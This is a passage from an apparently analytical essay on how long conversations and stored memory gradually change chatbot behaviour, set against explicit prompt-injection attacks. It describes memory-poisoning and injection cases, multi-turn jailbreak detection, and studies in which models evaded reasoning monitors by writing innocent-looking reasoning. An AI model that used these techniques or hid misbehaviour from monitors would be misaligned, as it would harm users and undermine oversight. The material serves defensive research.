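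### Whether conditioning deserves equal priority

There is a good case for giving conditioning a lower priority than explicit attacks, even if Yu and colleagues are right that safety research has largely overlooked it.

Gradual conditioning is slower and less precise than explicit instruction. A hundred homicide stories made GPT-4.1-mini somewhat worse at a moral test, whereas EchoLeak needed only one email. Such stories made some models more tolerant and others stricter, so an attacker could not count on the direction of the change. An attacker also could not use them to make a model send a particular file to a particular address.

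A new session usually ends the influence of gradual conditioning as well. Explicit attacks are also mostly limited to one session, but their results can be permanent, such as when an attacker steals a document. Bad advice from a conditioned model causes lasting harm only if someone acts on it.

Anyone who can feed a model a hundred stories can usually feed it an instruction. Attackers would therefore choose conditioning mainly when a filter blocks instructions or when their goal is vague, such as making people distrust their teachers. Conditioning may become more attractive as defences against instructions improve. So far, there are documented injection attacks on widely used products but no comparable documented case of deliberate conditioning. Chang and colleagues write that indirect prompt injection is widely considered the top security threat to AI agents.

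These arguments are strong against deliberate conditioning but weaker against the unintended kind. Slowness doesn't matter when someone already talks to a companion app every evening, and imprecision doesn't matter when nobody is trying to produce a particular result. The total harm depends on how many people have such conversations, how often the model's advice gets worse, and what people do with that advice. Only the first is known to be large, and we lack numbers for the other two. Instruction attacks get some of their attention because they are easy to test, which doesn't tell us how much harm conditioning does.

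Which threat to address first should therefore depend on the product. An agent that can read a company's mail and send messages needs protection from explicit instructions first, because a single successful attack could do serious harm. A companion app with no tools has little to leak beyond what its user has confided, and it does harm mainly through what it tells people who trust it, so conditioning deserves at least as much attention there as jailbreaks.

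The two threats can also work together. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues found that harmless personal memories can lead a model to misjudge a user's intentions and treat a harmful request as legitimate, which they call intent legitimation. Developers who want a model to reliably refuse explicit harmful requests therefore have reason to study the memories it has accumulated beforehand.

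### One visitor conditioning a kiosk for the next

Yu and colleagues illustrate deliberate conditioning with a public kiosk, where an animated figure offers services such as counselling to students. Anyone can use it, often without logging in. An attacker talks to the figure at length and tells stories that make cruel or dishonest behaviour seem normal. A student who later asks for help with bullying receives cynical advice.

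This works only if the attacker's text is still in the context window when the student arrives, and BreakingBad did not test that step. It placed the stories in the context before the request, so its results apply to a kiosk that has already carried the text over. The kiosk's software determines which earlier messages the model receives. If it starts a new conversation for each visitor and stores nothing, the attacker has no effect on the student.

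The most mundane failure occurs when a kiosk without a login doesn't detect that one visitor has replaced another. A student who steps up moments after the attacker might then continue the same conversation. A "start again" button and a short time limit would remove most of this risk.

Personal assistants largely prevent one person's stories from affecting another's advice by keeping a separate memory for each user. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen et al., 2026) describes the usual design in products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in which the software extracts facts and preferences from a user's past chats and adds them to the start of that user's new ones. The problem could still occur if people shared an account, as a family or a classroom might.

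Some workplace agents carry text between users so that colleagues can benefit from each other's work. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies two such agents. The first answers questions about hospital records and keeps a memory bank of past questions and solutions, which it consults for every user. The second works in a Slack-style workspace and has everyone's messages in its context.

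The researchers wrote harmless conventions that one user might introduce, then gave the agent a related task from another user. In one example, a user explains that "last year" means the past twelve months. A later user who means the calendar year then gets the wrong number of patients, with no sign of the error. The first user's text changed the result in 60% and 71% of runs on two hospital databases and in 57% of runs in the workspace. Without that text, the agent had completed all of these tasks correctly.

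Text can therefore pass from one user to another and cause errors without an attacker. The rates do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the conventions to cause errors and paired them with tasks the conventions would affect. They also tested only GPT-4o. More importantly for the kiosk, each convention was a definite rule about how to do a task, which may be much easier to pass on than a bleak outlook. The effect varied even among such rules. In the workspace, a user's interpretation of a term affected 83% of later runs, but a user's way of processing or formatting data affected only 20%. No study appears to have tested whether one person's grim stories change the advice another person gets.

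Developers can block this route when users don't need to share memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with simulated users in which a pooled memory exposed one user's entries to another. Dividing the memory by user or checking who owned each entry stopped this. An agent that serves a team cannot separate memory this strictly without losing the benefit of sharing it.

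The kiosk scenario is more plausible with one visitor than with two. If a bullied student talks for an hour before asking for advice, his own stories are already in the context window, so nothing has to carry over between visitors. But some change in the advice could then be justified.

### How stored memory extends an influence

An influence can outlast its session if the assistant saves a note that the software loads into later conversations. The note may come from a single instruction or from weeks of ordinary chat.

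Microsoft (2026) documented the first kind in a report on what it calls AI recommendation poisoning. Companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opened the visitor's assistant with a ready-made request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct examples from 31 real businesses, including a security vendor and companies in health, finance and law.

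These figures are counts of attempts. Microsoft does not report how many assistants stored the instruction, and says that success varied between products and over time. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in its own Copilot.

When such an attempt succeeds, an explicit instruction attack has much the same result as conditioning. Weeks later, the user asks which supplier to choose, and the assistant recommends the company that planted the note. The question is harmless and the recommendation breaks no rule. The best chance to catch the instruction was when the user clicked, but the text arrived in the user's input box, so a model that ranks instructions by source would give it the user's authority.

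Chang and colleagues describe a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein. The assistant summarised the document correctly, but after the user's next reply it saved a malicious instruction to memory. The instruction affected later conversations, and deleting the document would not have removed it.

Ordinary conversation can also leave risky notes in an agent's memory. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its memory and working rules in text files it can edit. If a user in a hurry tells it to send one email without checking first, the agent might note that this user does not want to confirm emails. That note would turn a one-time exception into a permanent rule.

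The researchers simulated 24-turn conversations about everyday tasks and scored the resulting changes to the agent's files. They rated each changed file from 0 to 3 on three dangers: weaker permission requirements, broader tool use and less restraint in acting alone. They then multiplied each file's average rating by a weight from 1 to 3 for the file's importance, and added up the scores of all the files. For example, a change to the main memory file (weight 3) with ratings of 2, 0 and 1 scores 3 × 1 = 3.

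For comparison, they added a single injected instruction to the same conversations in four different ways.

| Model | Routine conversation | Same conversation plus an injection (range over four types) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.52 | 4.03 to 4.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.47 | 5.03 to 5.96 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.66 | 5.73 to 7.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.90 | 3.66 to 4.96 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that routine chat can harm stored memory almost as much as an injection. The design does not quite support this, because every injected version also contained the routine conversation. The injections added little to the harm the conversation had already done, and for each model at least one type of injection scored lower than the conversation alone. The main comparison did not test an injection in an otherwise empty chat, which might score much lower or higher than routine conversation.

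The scores are also easier to raise than actual harm, because they rate what the agent wrote down rather than what it later did. GPT-5.4 wrote the conversations around themes such as "confirmation erosion", so they were more likely than average to produce risky notes. Fifty conversations based on real users' chats had lower but not negligible scores. When people judged a sample of the changes, the scoring method had flagged 87% of those they considered risky, but also many they considered minor.

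Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested whether a user's questionable claim in one chat affects an agent's answers in a later one. They ran sixteen models in OpenClaw and a similar program, Hermes-Agent. After a five-turn chat in which a user made the claim, the researchers wiped the conversation, keeping only the agent's own notes, and asked three neutral questions in a new session. In one case, the user had insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and had named the alternative "Sentimental Archiving". The agent noted this as the user's preference. When later asked for a decluttering guide for a client, it told the client to catalogue every item by that method.

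When the agent had saved the claim, at least one later answer relied on it in 68.1% of runs, compared with 35.6% when it had not. Memory cannot explain the 35.6%, since nothing carried over. In those runs, presumably either the model would have taken the user's side anyway or the automated judge wrongly detected agreement. MiniMax-M2.7 in OpenClaw failed in 76.2% of runs but saved the claim in only 29.8%, so it must have failed in about two thirds or more of the runs where it had not saved the claim.

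The 32.5-point difference could still overstate the effect of memory, because the agents chose what to save and may have saved claims they were already inclined to accept. A further test makes it less likely that this selection explains the whole difference. When Mao and colleagues firmly instructed MiniMax-M3 not to save such claims, its failure rate fell to that of runs in which it had saved nothing. If the notes had no effect of their own, preventing them should have left the rate unchanged.

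In 38.8% of runs, the saved note also gave the claim more authority than the user had, for example by recording a passing opinion as a settled fact. A one-line note leaves out most of the hesitations and context in a long conversation. Saved claims also raised the failure rate on other subjects by about 20 points.

Newer models did much better in these tests. In Hermes-Agent, the overall failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for its successor, GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol also saved claims in only 20% of runs, compared with 59% for GPT-5.5.

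In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka and colleagues skipped the saving step and gave 18 models a list of memories about a user, followed by a question that called for an objective answer. Models deferred to the user's stored beliefs on a median of 97% of the questions. That figure is close to a worst case. The researchers had used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a failure if any of three answers was bad. Failure was still avoidable on some questions, since GPT-5.2 failed on only 59%.

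Stored notes are short enough for a defender to check. A user can read twenty saved notes and delete the wrong ones, as Microsoft advises, but nobody will reread a million words of conversation. Reviewing notes works best when a note names a company the user has never heard of. A note such as "prefers realistic advice to false hope" would look accurate and harmless, even though it might be the only remaining trace of a month of discouraging conversations.

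### How rules treat the two threats

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, the kind of product in which unintended conditioning is most likely. It defines them as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, and some voice-controlled speakers. The law's duties apply whether or not anyone has attacked the system.

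The duties mostly concern particular subjects and elapsed time. An operator must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they have made. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

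The three-hour reminder is the only one of these duties tied to the length of a conversation, and it would not have covered Brooks, who was an adult. The law does not require an operator to check whether a chatbot's advice has worsened over time. A bullied student told by a chatbot that it is safer to stop hoping for help would have no obvious claim unless the operator had broken one of the specific duties, for example by having no protocol for suicidal users.

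The definition also fits the kiosk badly. A kiosk that keeps no memory of past visitors probably does not sustain a relationship with anyone, so the law would not cover it. The law may also not cover a kiosk that keeps one stranger's stories in memory when the next arrives, even though only that kiosk would allow Yu and colleagues' attack.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, is organised around the model rather than its relationship with a user. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including help with weapons and cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. Their safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking.

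Explicit instruction attacks therefore fit the code well. The nearest category for conditioning is harmful manipulation, which the code describes as strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. A developer could plausibly apply this category to a campaign that plants biased notes in millions of assistants, but it is much harder to apply to a chatbot that becomes discouraging within individual conversations without anyone planning it.

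## Detecting and measuring a change that no single message shows

Detecting gradual conditioning requires judging the whole conversation. Unlike a message-level filter, a conversation-level detector scores each new message together with everything before it, so the same sentence can score low at the start of a chat and high an hour later.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) uses this difference to define accumulated risk. A conversation meets the definition if it breaks a policy as a whole, every message scores below an alarm threshold when read alone, and at least one message scores above a threshold when the detector also reads the history. The first condition excludes most gradual conditioning, because discouraging advice usually breaks no policy. A dataset built on this definition would label such a conversation safe.

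Even with ordinary attacks, a detector can seem to track how a conversation develops when it is only counting messages. Mishra and colleagues found that in one existing collection every gradual attack had three user messages and every other conversation had one, so the number of messages was enough to separate them perfectly. They therefore built a set of 1,200 eight-turn conversations in which the attacks are matched with harmless conversations on the same topics.

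They also tested detectors on 972 conversations written by people, each with three user messages. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Their own detector, trained only on artificial conversations, scored 0.919. Two general moderation models, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3, scored 0.997 and 0.695. The attacks and the harmless conversations came from different collections, so differences in style may explain some of this success.

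### A running total

The sequential monitor in Pratap and colleagues' audit added up suspicion scores from turn to turn and never let the total fall below zero. *SafeDream* (2026) uses the same rule but first subtracts the average score in harmless conversations from each message's score, so ordinary messages tend to bring the total down.

Suppose a scorer rates each message's bleakness from 0 to 10, the baseline is 2, and an alarm sounds when the running total reaches 10. A separate filter blocks any message that scores 8 or more. The table shows each message's score, then the running total, for three invented conversations.

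| Message | Slow build-up | One bitter remark | Crime novelist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 4 / 2 |
| 2 | 3 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 5 / 5 |
| 3 | 4 / 3 | 7 / 5 | 3 / 6 |
| 4 | 3 / 4 | 1 / 4 | 5 / 9 |
| 5 | 4 / 6 | 2 / 4 | 4 / 11, alarm |
| 6 | 5 / 9 | 1 / 3 | 5 / 14 |
| 7 | 4 / 11, alarm | 1 / 2 | 4 / 16 |
| 8 | 5 / 14 | 1 / 1 | 4 / 18 |

The message filter would let everything through. The running total flags the slow build-up at the seventh message, while the effect of the single bitter remark on the total fades. But it also flags a novelist working on a murder story, at the fifth message. With the threshold raised to 15, it would miss the build-up and still flag the novelist.

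No threshold can fix this, because the scorer measures bleakness and the novelist's messages really are bleaker. Scoring the chatbot's answers instead would avoid flagging a grieving user who gets kind answers, but it might still flag the novelist, since the chatbot's drafts would be grim too.

Averaging the scores would be worse than adding them up. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, points out that if every message scores 0.5, the average stays at 0.5, below a threshold of 0.7, however long the conversation lasts. Corll instead takes the highest score and adds bonuses, chiefly 0.45 times the share of messages that look suspicious. A conversation of four messages that each score 0.5 then scores 0.95. A harmless opening lowers the share of suspicious messages and so reduces the bonus, and some attacks went undetected this way.

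In a test on 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, the formula detected 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.20% of the harmless conversations. The false alarms came from role-play, creative writing and discussions of what AI can do. The formula detected none of the Crescendo-style attacks in a separate collection, because those attacks use innocent language and the formula relies on phrases typical of injections, which are also unlikely to appear in an account of a lonely childhood.

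### The path of a conversation

A detector can also track how a conversation moves rather than what its messages say. In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) used embeddings to represent each message as a point, so that a conversation forms a path with a length and a shape. They generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks of at most eight turns each on four open models, then trained simple classifiers to tell from the path whether an attack had succeeded.

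The classifiers initially reached an AUROC of 0.991, almost entirely because successful attacks were shorter, ending after 3.3 turns on average while failed ones used all eight. When the researchers compared only conversations cut to the same six turns, AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. About 30% of the attacks that the classifiers then marked as successes had succeeded, compared with 22% for random guessing. Some signal was present after only two turns, when a content filter did no better than chance.

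Every conversation in this test was an attack, so the classifiers learned to tell successful attacks from failed ones. The test did not show whether they could tell an attack from an ordinary chat, which has no forbidden goal and may not follow a distinctive path.

In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), Husieva and Alvarez examined the models' internal activations instead. They ran three kinds of multi-turn attack, including Crescendo, on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Much as Lu and colleagues did for the Assistant Axis, they found a direction in the activations, in this case by subtracting the average for harmless conversations from the average for harmful ones. They then tested how well a model's position along that direction distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones.

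The separation grew clearer from early turns to late ones and was best when the model had the full history. Giving the model only the latest message, or pasting the whole conversation into one message, generally made the separation worse. The direction had little in common with the one that distinguished successful attacks from failed ones. This suggests that a model's activations can indicate harm even when the model complies. If so, a monitor that reads those activations might catch attacks that the model fails to refuse.

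Part of the growing clarity may come from the messages, since attackers often state their aim more openly towards the end, an explanation Husieva and Alvarez also offer. They also found that a direction learned from one kind of attack usually worked less well on another. Like Ozmen and Majumdar, they tested only escalation towards a forbidden goal. Gradual conditioning presumably differs more from all three attacks than they differ from one another, so a detector trained on them could easily miss it.

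### A formula for the tipping point

*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), a February preprint by two physicists at George Washington University, proposes a formula for when a model's answers will turn from acceptable to unacceptable. The formula appeared in the journal *Patterns* that October.

The formula uses vectors taken from late in the model's processing. B is the average for a few sentences typical of an acceptable answer, such as "The Earth is round", and D is the average for an unacceptable one, such as "The Earth is flat". P_i stands for each part of the conversation so far. The number of acceptable statements before the turn is

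n* = Σ (P_i·B − P_i·D) exp(P_i·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B/T)]

rounded up, where T is a constant. The top line measures how far the conversation favours B over D, and the exponentials weight each part by the attention it receives. The bottom line measures how much of that lead each further acceptable statement uses up.

For example, suppose there is one earlier message, with P·B = 0.32 and P·D = 0.21, a lead of 0.11. If B·D = 0.72 and B·B = 0.64, each acceptable statement reduces the lead by 0.08. Without the exponential weights, n* is 0.11/0.08, or about 1.4, so the model would turn after two statements. If the lead is negative at the start, the model turns at once.

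Any text that leans towards D shortens the lead, even if it contains no instruction, so in theory the formula applies to gradual conditioning as well as to explicit instruction attacks.

The tests are much narrower than the theory. According to Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue*, the formula correctly predicted in 19 of 21 cases whether a model would turn immediately, later or never. The cases came from seven small, older open models. In the preprint's 18 cases, the formula was right 16 times, but always predicting an immediate turn would have been right 13 times. The formula also handles negation poorly, because the vectors for "The Earth is not flat" and "The Earth is flat" are similar.

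Wei Xing, an AI lecturer at the University of Sheffield, told Live Science (*Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*) that the simplified model cannot represent safety training, the main defence in current assistants. Johnson replied that the tested models have the same basic design as leading ones. That is true, but safety training makes an assistant's answers differ from a basic model's, so only tests on assistants can resolve the disagreement.

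Johnson and Huo's *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from real chats with 19 people who had reported psychological harm. An undesirable reply was more likely when the user's last message was undesirable, and also when more of the earlier conversation was undesirable. The length of the conversation made no detectable difference.

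This is useful evidence that content matters more than length in conversations like Allan Brooks's. It does not test the formula directly, because the analysis used message labels, not the models' internal vectors. Earlier undesirable content would also predict later undesirable content if users kept returning to the same subject. Johnson and Huo reject that explanation because the odds ratio was 4.7 for the earlier share and 2.7 for the last message. But a share and a single message are different kinds of quantity, so comparing their odds ratios does not rule it out.

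### Calibrating the measurement

A monitor watches live conversations, but a before-and-after test such as Geng and colleagues' does not. The test is informative only if the tester knows how much a model's answers would vary anyway.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tests the instrument much as laboratories check a scale. Kaplan first compared two batches of answers from an unchanged model, where the true difference is zero. The batches typically differed by about 3 percentage points on questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more resources than its task needs. Kaplan then trained copies of two small open models on known doses of subtly harmful medical advice, to see whether the reading rose with the dose. Kaplan also reports the smallest change the instrument could reliably detect, which was 3 to 11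 points on the self-interest questions.

One experiment used accumulated text instead of training. Before each question, Kaplan placed 100 medical exchanges written as though the model, Qwen3.5-9B, had given the answers. After 100 harmful exchanges, the model's self-interest score was within one point of its score after 100 correct ones, and a real difference of more than 2.5 points is unlikely given the data. The model gave no harmful answers to the new medical questions it answered.

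However, the harmful exchanges often caused the model to keep reasoning until it reached its length limit, leaving 55 of 790 test questions and 46 of 240 medical questions unanswered. After correct exchanges, it answered every question.

This test is better controlled than BreakingBad because the comparison text covered the same medical questions. Its result agrees with Liu, Wang and colleagues' finding that reckless advice in a model's earlier turns rarely made its later answers misaligned. But the model reasoned before answering, and Kaplan's other experiments show that reasoning can hide drift. A copy trained on 75% harmful advice looked normal with reasoning on but gave the aligned answer 30 points less often with it off. The 100 exchanges might also have had a larger effect with reasoning off. The test questions concerned self-interest, shutdown and harmful requests, so a model could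 pass all of them and still give a student hopeless advice.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Yu and colleagues propose monitoring the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They report that after grim stories the damage often appeared in this reasoning first. A monitor could look for cynicism, excuses for unethical behaviour or a loss of moral concern.

Kaplan's results count against relying on a model's reasoning to reveal drift, at least when the drift comes from training. In the copy trained on 75% harmful advice, the reasoning and the answers were each aligned about 95% of the time. In the copy trained only on harmful advice, the reasoning was aligned more often than the answers. Of 335 replies, 22 had aligned reasoning followed by a misaligned answer, and five had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer. Drift caused by stories may be different, but Yu and colleagues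 give no comparable count.

Using such a monitor in training can also make the monitor less reliable. Kaplan cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model whenever a monitor caught misbehaviour in its reasoning. The model kept misbehaving but learned to write reasoning that looked innocent.

Long transcripts are also harder to monitor. Martin and Roger found in *Classifier Context Rot* that leading models used as monitors missed a coding agent's dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

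### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when drift is rare. If 0.1% of a million conversations have drifted, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 900 conversations correctly and 9,990 wrongly.

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Drifted | 1,000 | 900 |
| Not drifted | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

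Only about 8% of the alarms (900 of 10,890) are correct. Catching every drifted conversation would raise this to only 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

Corll's detector has nearly the same error rates as this example, but 81.5% of its alarms were correct because attacks made up 5.5% of the test conversations. If attacks made up 0.1%, only about 7% of the alarms would be correct.

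A second check on the flagged conversations would help greatly if its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's. With the same error rates, it would leave 810 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. In practice, the novelist would probably set off both checks. Long conversations also produce more false alarms, because a running total has more chances to cross its threshold. A false alarm rate measured on eight-message chats could therefore greatly underestimate the rate for someone who talks to a companion app every evening.

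False alarms also reduce users' privacy. If employees read every flagged conversation, they would read nearly ten thousand innocent ones. A detector that responds to bleakness would disproportionately flag the chats of people who are grieving or describing abuse.

The detector also has to store information. A running total is only a number, but a reviewer needs the text behind an alarm to check it. Mishra and colleagues' system goes further and records details from a conversation, such as names and places, weighted by how sensitive they are. It can then detect when harmless details add up to a private profile, but to do this it has to build much the same profile.

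Companies cannot monitor people who use chatbots offline, as Live Science says some doctors, lawyers and soldiers do for privacy. Johnson and Huo suggest their formula as a lightweight check that could run on a phone. A warning shown only to the user would reveal nothing to a company, but someone in Brooks's position might ask the chatbot about the warning and be reassured again.

### Designing a sound test of conditioning

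An experiment that changed only the content of the conversation could establish whether stories without a forbidden goal make a chatbot's advice worse, which none of these detectors can do.

The final question should be worded identically in every condition and be unrelated to the stories, so that the stories would not justify a different answer. For example, after an hour of stories about strangers who betrayed each other, the user might ask whether to join a local choir. Raters who do not know what came before would then judge how discouraging each answer is.

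The comparison conversation should have the same number of messages and tokens but a neutral subject, such as gardening. Husieva and Alvarez included such a condition, with harmless filler matching the attack in depth and length. A stronger version would use Kaplan's doses, making a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the stories grim while keeping the total length fixed. If discouraging answers became more common as the share of grim stories rose, length could not explain the increase.

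The test also needs repeated samples. If 5% of answers were discouraging after neutral stories and 10% after grim ones, the test would need about 430 independent answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many answers to one question would show little about advice in general, so the test should use many questions. Kaplan used 30 questions on self-interest, each in six wordings. Comparing two batches from the neutral condition would show how large a difference chance alone produces. Such checks are uncommon. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

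The last condition is a reset, in which the tester clears the grim conversation and asks the question again. A bare model's answers should return to what they were in a fresh chat. If they do not, something else has changed, such as the model version the company serves. With a product that has memory, the tester should open a new chat and leave the memory on. Any difference from a fresh account's answers, beyond chance variation, would then measure how much of the conversation's influence the product carried over.

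## Keeping a model's behaviour steady over a long interaction

Clearing a conversation is the surest way to end its influence on a model that has no memory between conversations, but it also deletes everything the user wanted the model to remember. Developers can instead repeat the model's instructions as the chat goes on, limit or separate its history, train the model on long conversations, or build breaks and referrals into the product. Yu and colleagues suggest several such measures against the drift they saw in BreakingBad but tested none of them. Developers who can alter a model's activations while it runs can also use activation capping.

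### Reminders

Yu and colleagues call their first proposal alignment anchoring. The system would regularly add a short reminder to the context, telling the model to be empathetic, fair and constructive and to consider the user's wellbeing. The proposal makes sense if a model's original instructions have less effect as a conversation gets longer, and there is evidence that they do.

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which two copies of Meta's Llama 2 talked to each other. Each copy had its own system prompt (instructions a developer places before the first message), such as an instruction to always reply in French. To test one copy, the researchers replaced the other's latest message with a fixed question and checked whether the answer still followed the tested copy's own system prompt.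 Adherence fell substantially within eight rounds. The tested copy also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it had never seen, so it must have picked up the behaviour from the partner's messages. This resembles gradual conditioning on a small scale.

Models may drift from their instructions because of changes in attention, the set of weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the system prompt's share of attention stayed level while the model wrote a reply but dropped from one reply to the next. Li, Liu and colleagues raised this share from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = ½, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. Both this and repeating the system prompt before the user's messages kept the model following its instructions for longer. But the stronger the intervention, the more the model's MMLU score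 fell, and repetition also took up much of the context window.

Newer models still drift from their instructions. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) told four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to play a student with ADHD in a 28-message conversation with a friend. After every four messages, judge models rated the student on 18 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 54. A falling total meant the model was slipping out of character.

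| What the model received during the conversation | Average score at first check | Average score at last check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| A two-sentence reminder, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| The full instructions again, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| Corrections aimed at the behaviour that had drifted | 26.6 | 18.9 |

A separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start, then wrote the targeted corrections. The researchers also tried sending the fixed reminders only when the judges detected drift, but on average this worked no better than sending them on a schedule, so monitoring was more useful for deciding what to correct than when to correct it.

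Leins and colleagues report that targeted correction slowed the decline by 87%, but that figure covers only the period after the second check, when corrections could begin to work. Over the whole conversation, the score fell by 7.7 points with correction and 19.9 without it, a reduction of about 61%. The correcting model also used the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored, so its corrections were partly aimed at the test itself.

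The fixed reminders seemed to wear off quickly. Each one stayed in the context for only one reply. The score barely changed over stretches that included a reminder and fell by about five points over those that did not, though the second group includes the steep decline at the beginning.

These results may understate how well reminders work against gradual conditioning. A distractible student is unlike the assistant persona, so the model's default manner may have pulled it out of character. A reminder to be a kind and steady assistant would reinforce that default manner rather than oppose it. However, a hundred bleak stories would push harder against the reminder than a chat about a school day.

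Drift may also have a limit. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations, and that reminders of the goal lowered the level at which it settled. But in the ADHD conversations, the score was still falling at the end.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) recommends giving coding agents short, single-purpose reminders just before they are likely to go wrong. One might tell the agent to run its tests after it edits a file. This uses fewer tokens than repeating the whole system prompt, but a companion app has no equally obvious moment for a reminder.

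One way to keep a model's behaviour steady is to tell it how the user is doing. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) simulated users from the posts of people who often wrote on Reddit about experiences such as paranoia or feeling unreal. These simulated users talked to GPT-5 and two small open models for 34 turns, and a classifier scored their language from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to such posts. The scores rose during the conversations, but stayed level or fell for simulated users without that history. The rise was much smaller when the researchers gave the model the user's current score before each reply.

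This is the closest published test of a reminder against unintended conditioning, but it measures language rather than belief. A chatbot could lower the score by changing the subject without helping the user. A small model also simulated every user from five old posts, and a real person might have resisted the change of tone.

### Anthropic's long-conversation reminder

Anthropic has used a reminder in its own product since at least 2025. According to its *System Prompts*, it adds the reminder to the end of a user's message to help Claude remember its instructions in long conversations.

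Fitzgerald's *The Long Conversation Problem* quotes a version of the reminder that told Claude to skip flattery, evaluate theories critically and watch for signs of mania or psychosis. These instructions are sensible for a conversation like Allan Brooks's. Fitzgerald objects that they also appeared in conversations that were going well, and that users could see them in Claude's displayed reasoning. People doing ordinary work saw Claude, which had been friendly, receive instructions to check their mental health and then turn cold. One user said that every long conversation ended up being about the reminders.

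The article is an opinion piece based on anonymous reports, so it does not show how many users had this experience. Anthropic does not appear to have published a test of whether the reminder reduces drift. Fitzgerald wants safeguards hidden from users, which would spare them the discomfort but leave them with no explanation when the chatbot's tone changes.

The reminder was still in use in September 2026, according to Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). By then, Anthropic had also told Claude to raise concerns about a user's mental health kindly, without auditing the conversation so far. This instruction might prevent some of the abrupt changes that users disliked.

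Attackers can also exploit reminders, because they arrive in the same place as the user's own words. A user could type a false reminder and attribute it to Anthropic. Anthropic therefore tells Claude that genuine reminders never loosen restrictions, and that it should be wary of any that seem to.

Specific instructions can help even without repetition. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested chatbots on conversations about teenagers' mental health, with and without an added prompt about teenage users. The prompt reduced Claude Opus 5.5's failure rate from 26.5% to 10.5% on criteria about acute harm, and from 25.3% to 2.4% on criteria about its identity as an AI and its relationship with the user. Even so, in some of the sample transcripts, chatbots kept to their boundaries at first but gave in after repeated requests.

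Anthropic's September prompt includes an instruction close to what the bullied student in BreakingBad needed. When someone describes a bad experience with mental-health care, Claude should acknowledge it without agreeing that avoiding future help is the rational conclusion. The instruction covers only professional care, so it might not apply to a student let down by teachers.

Fixes made in a system prompt reach only the users of products that include it. Anthropic dealt with regressions in how Fable 5 and Mythos 5 responded to talk of suicide and self-harm largely by changing the system prompt of its own chat product. Other companies' apps that run on Claude don't use that prompt, so a companion app would have to write its own.

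### Limits on history

A product can limit how much of the conversation the model sees, but keeping only the last few exchanges may not be enough. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied five successful Crescendo attacks on versions of Llama 3. They varied how much of the earlier conversation came before the same harmful final answer, and used the model's activations to estimate how much of that answer it represented as harmful. That share usually dropped sharply when they included one earlier exchange, and it kept falling as they added more. Five attacks are a small sample, and slow conditioning may depend more than Crescendo does on text from much earlier in the conversation.

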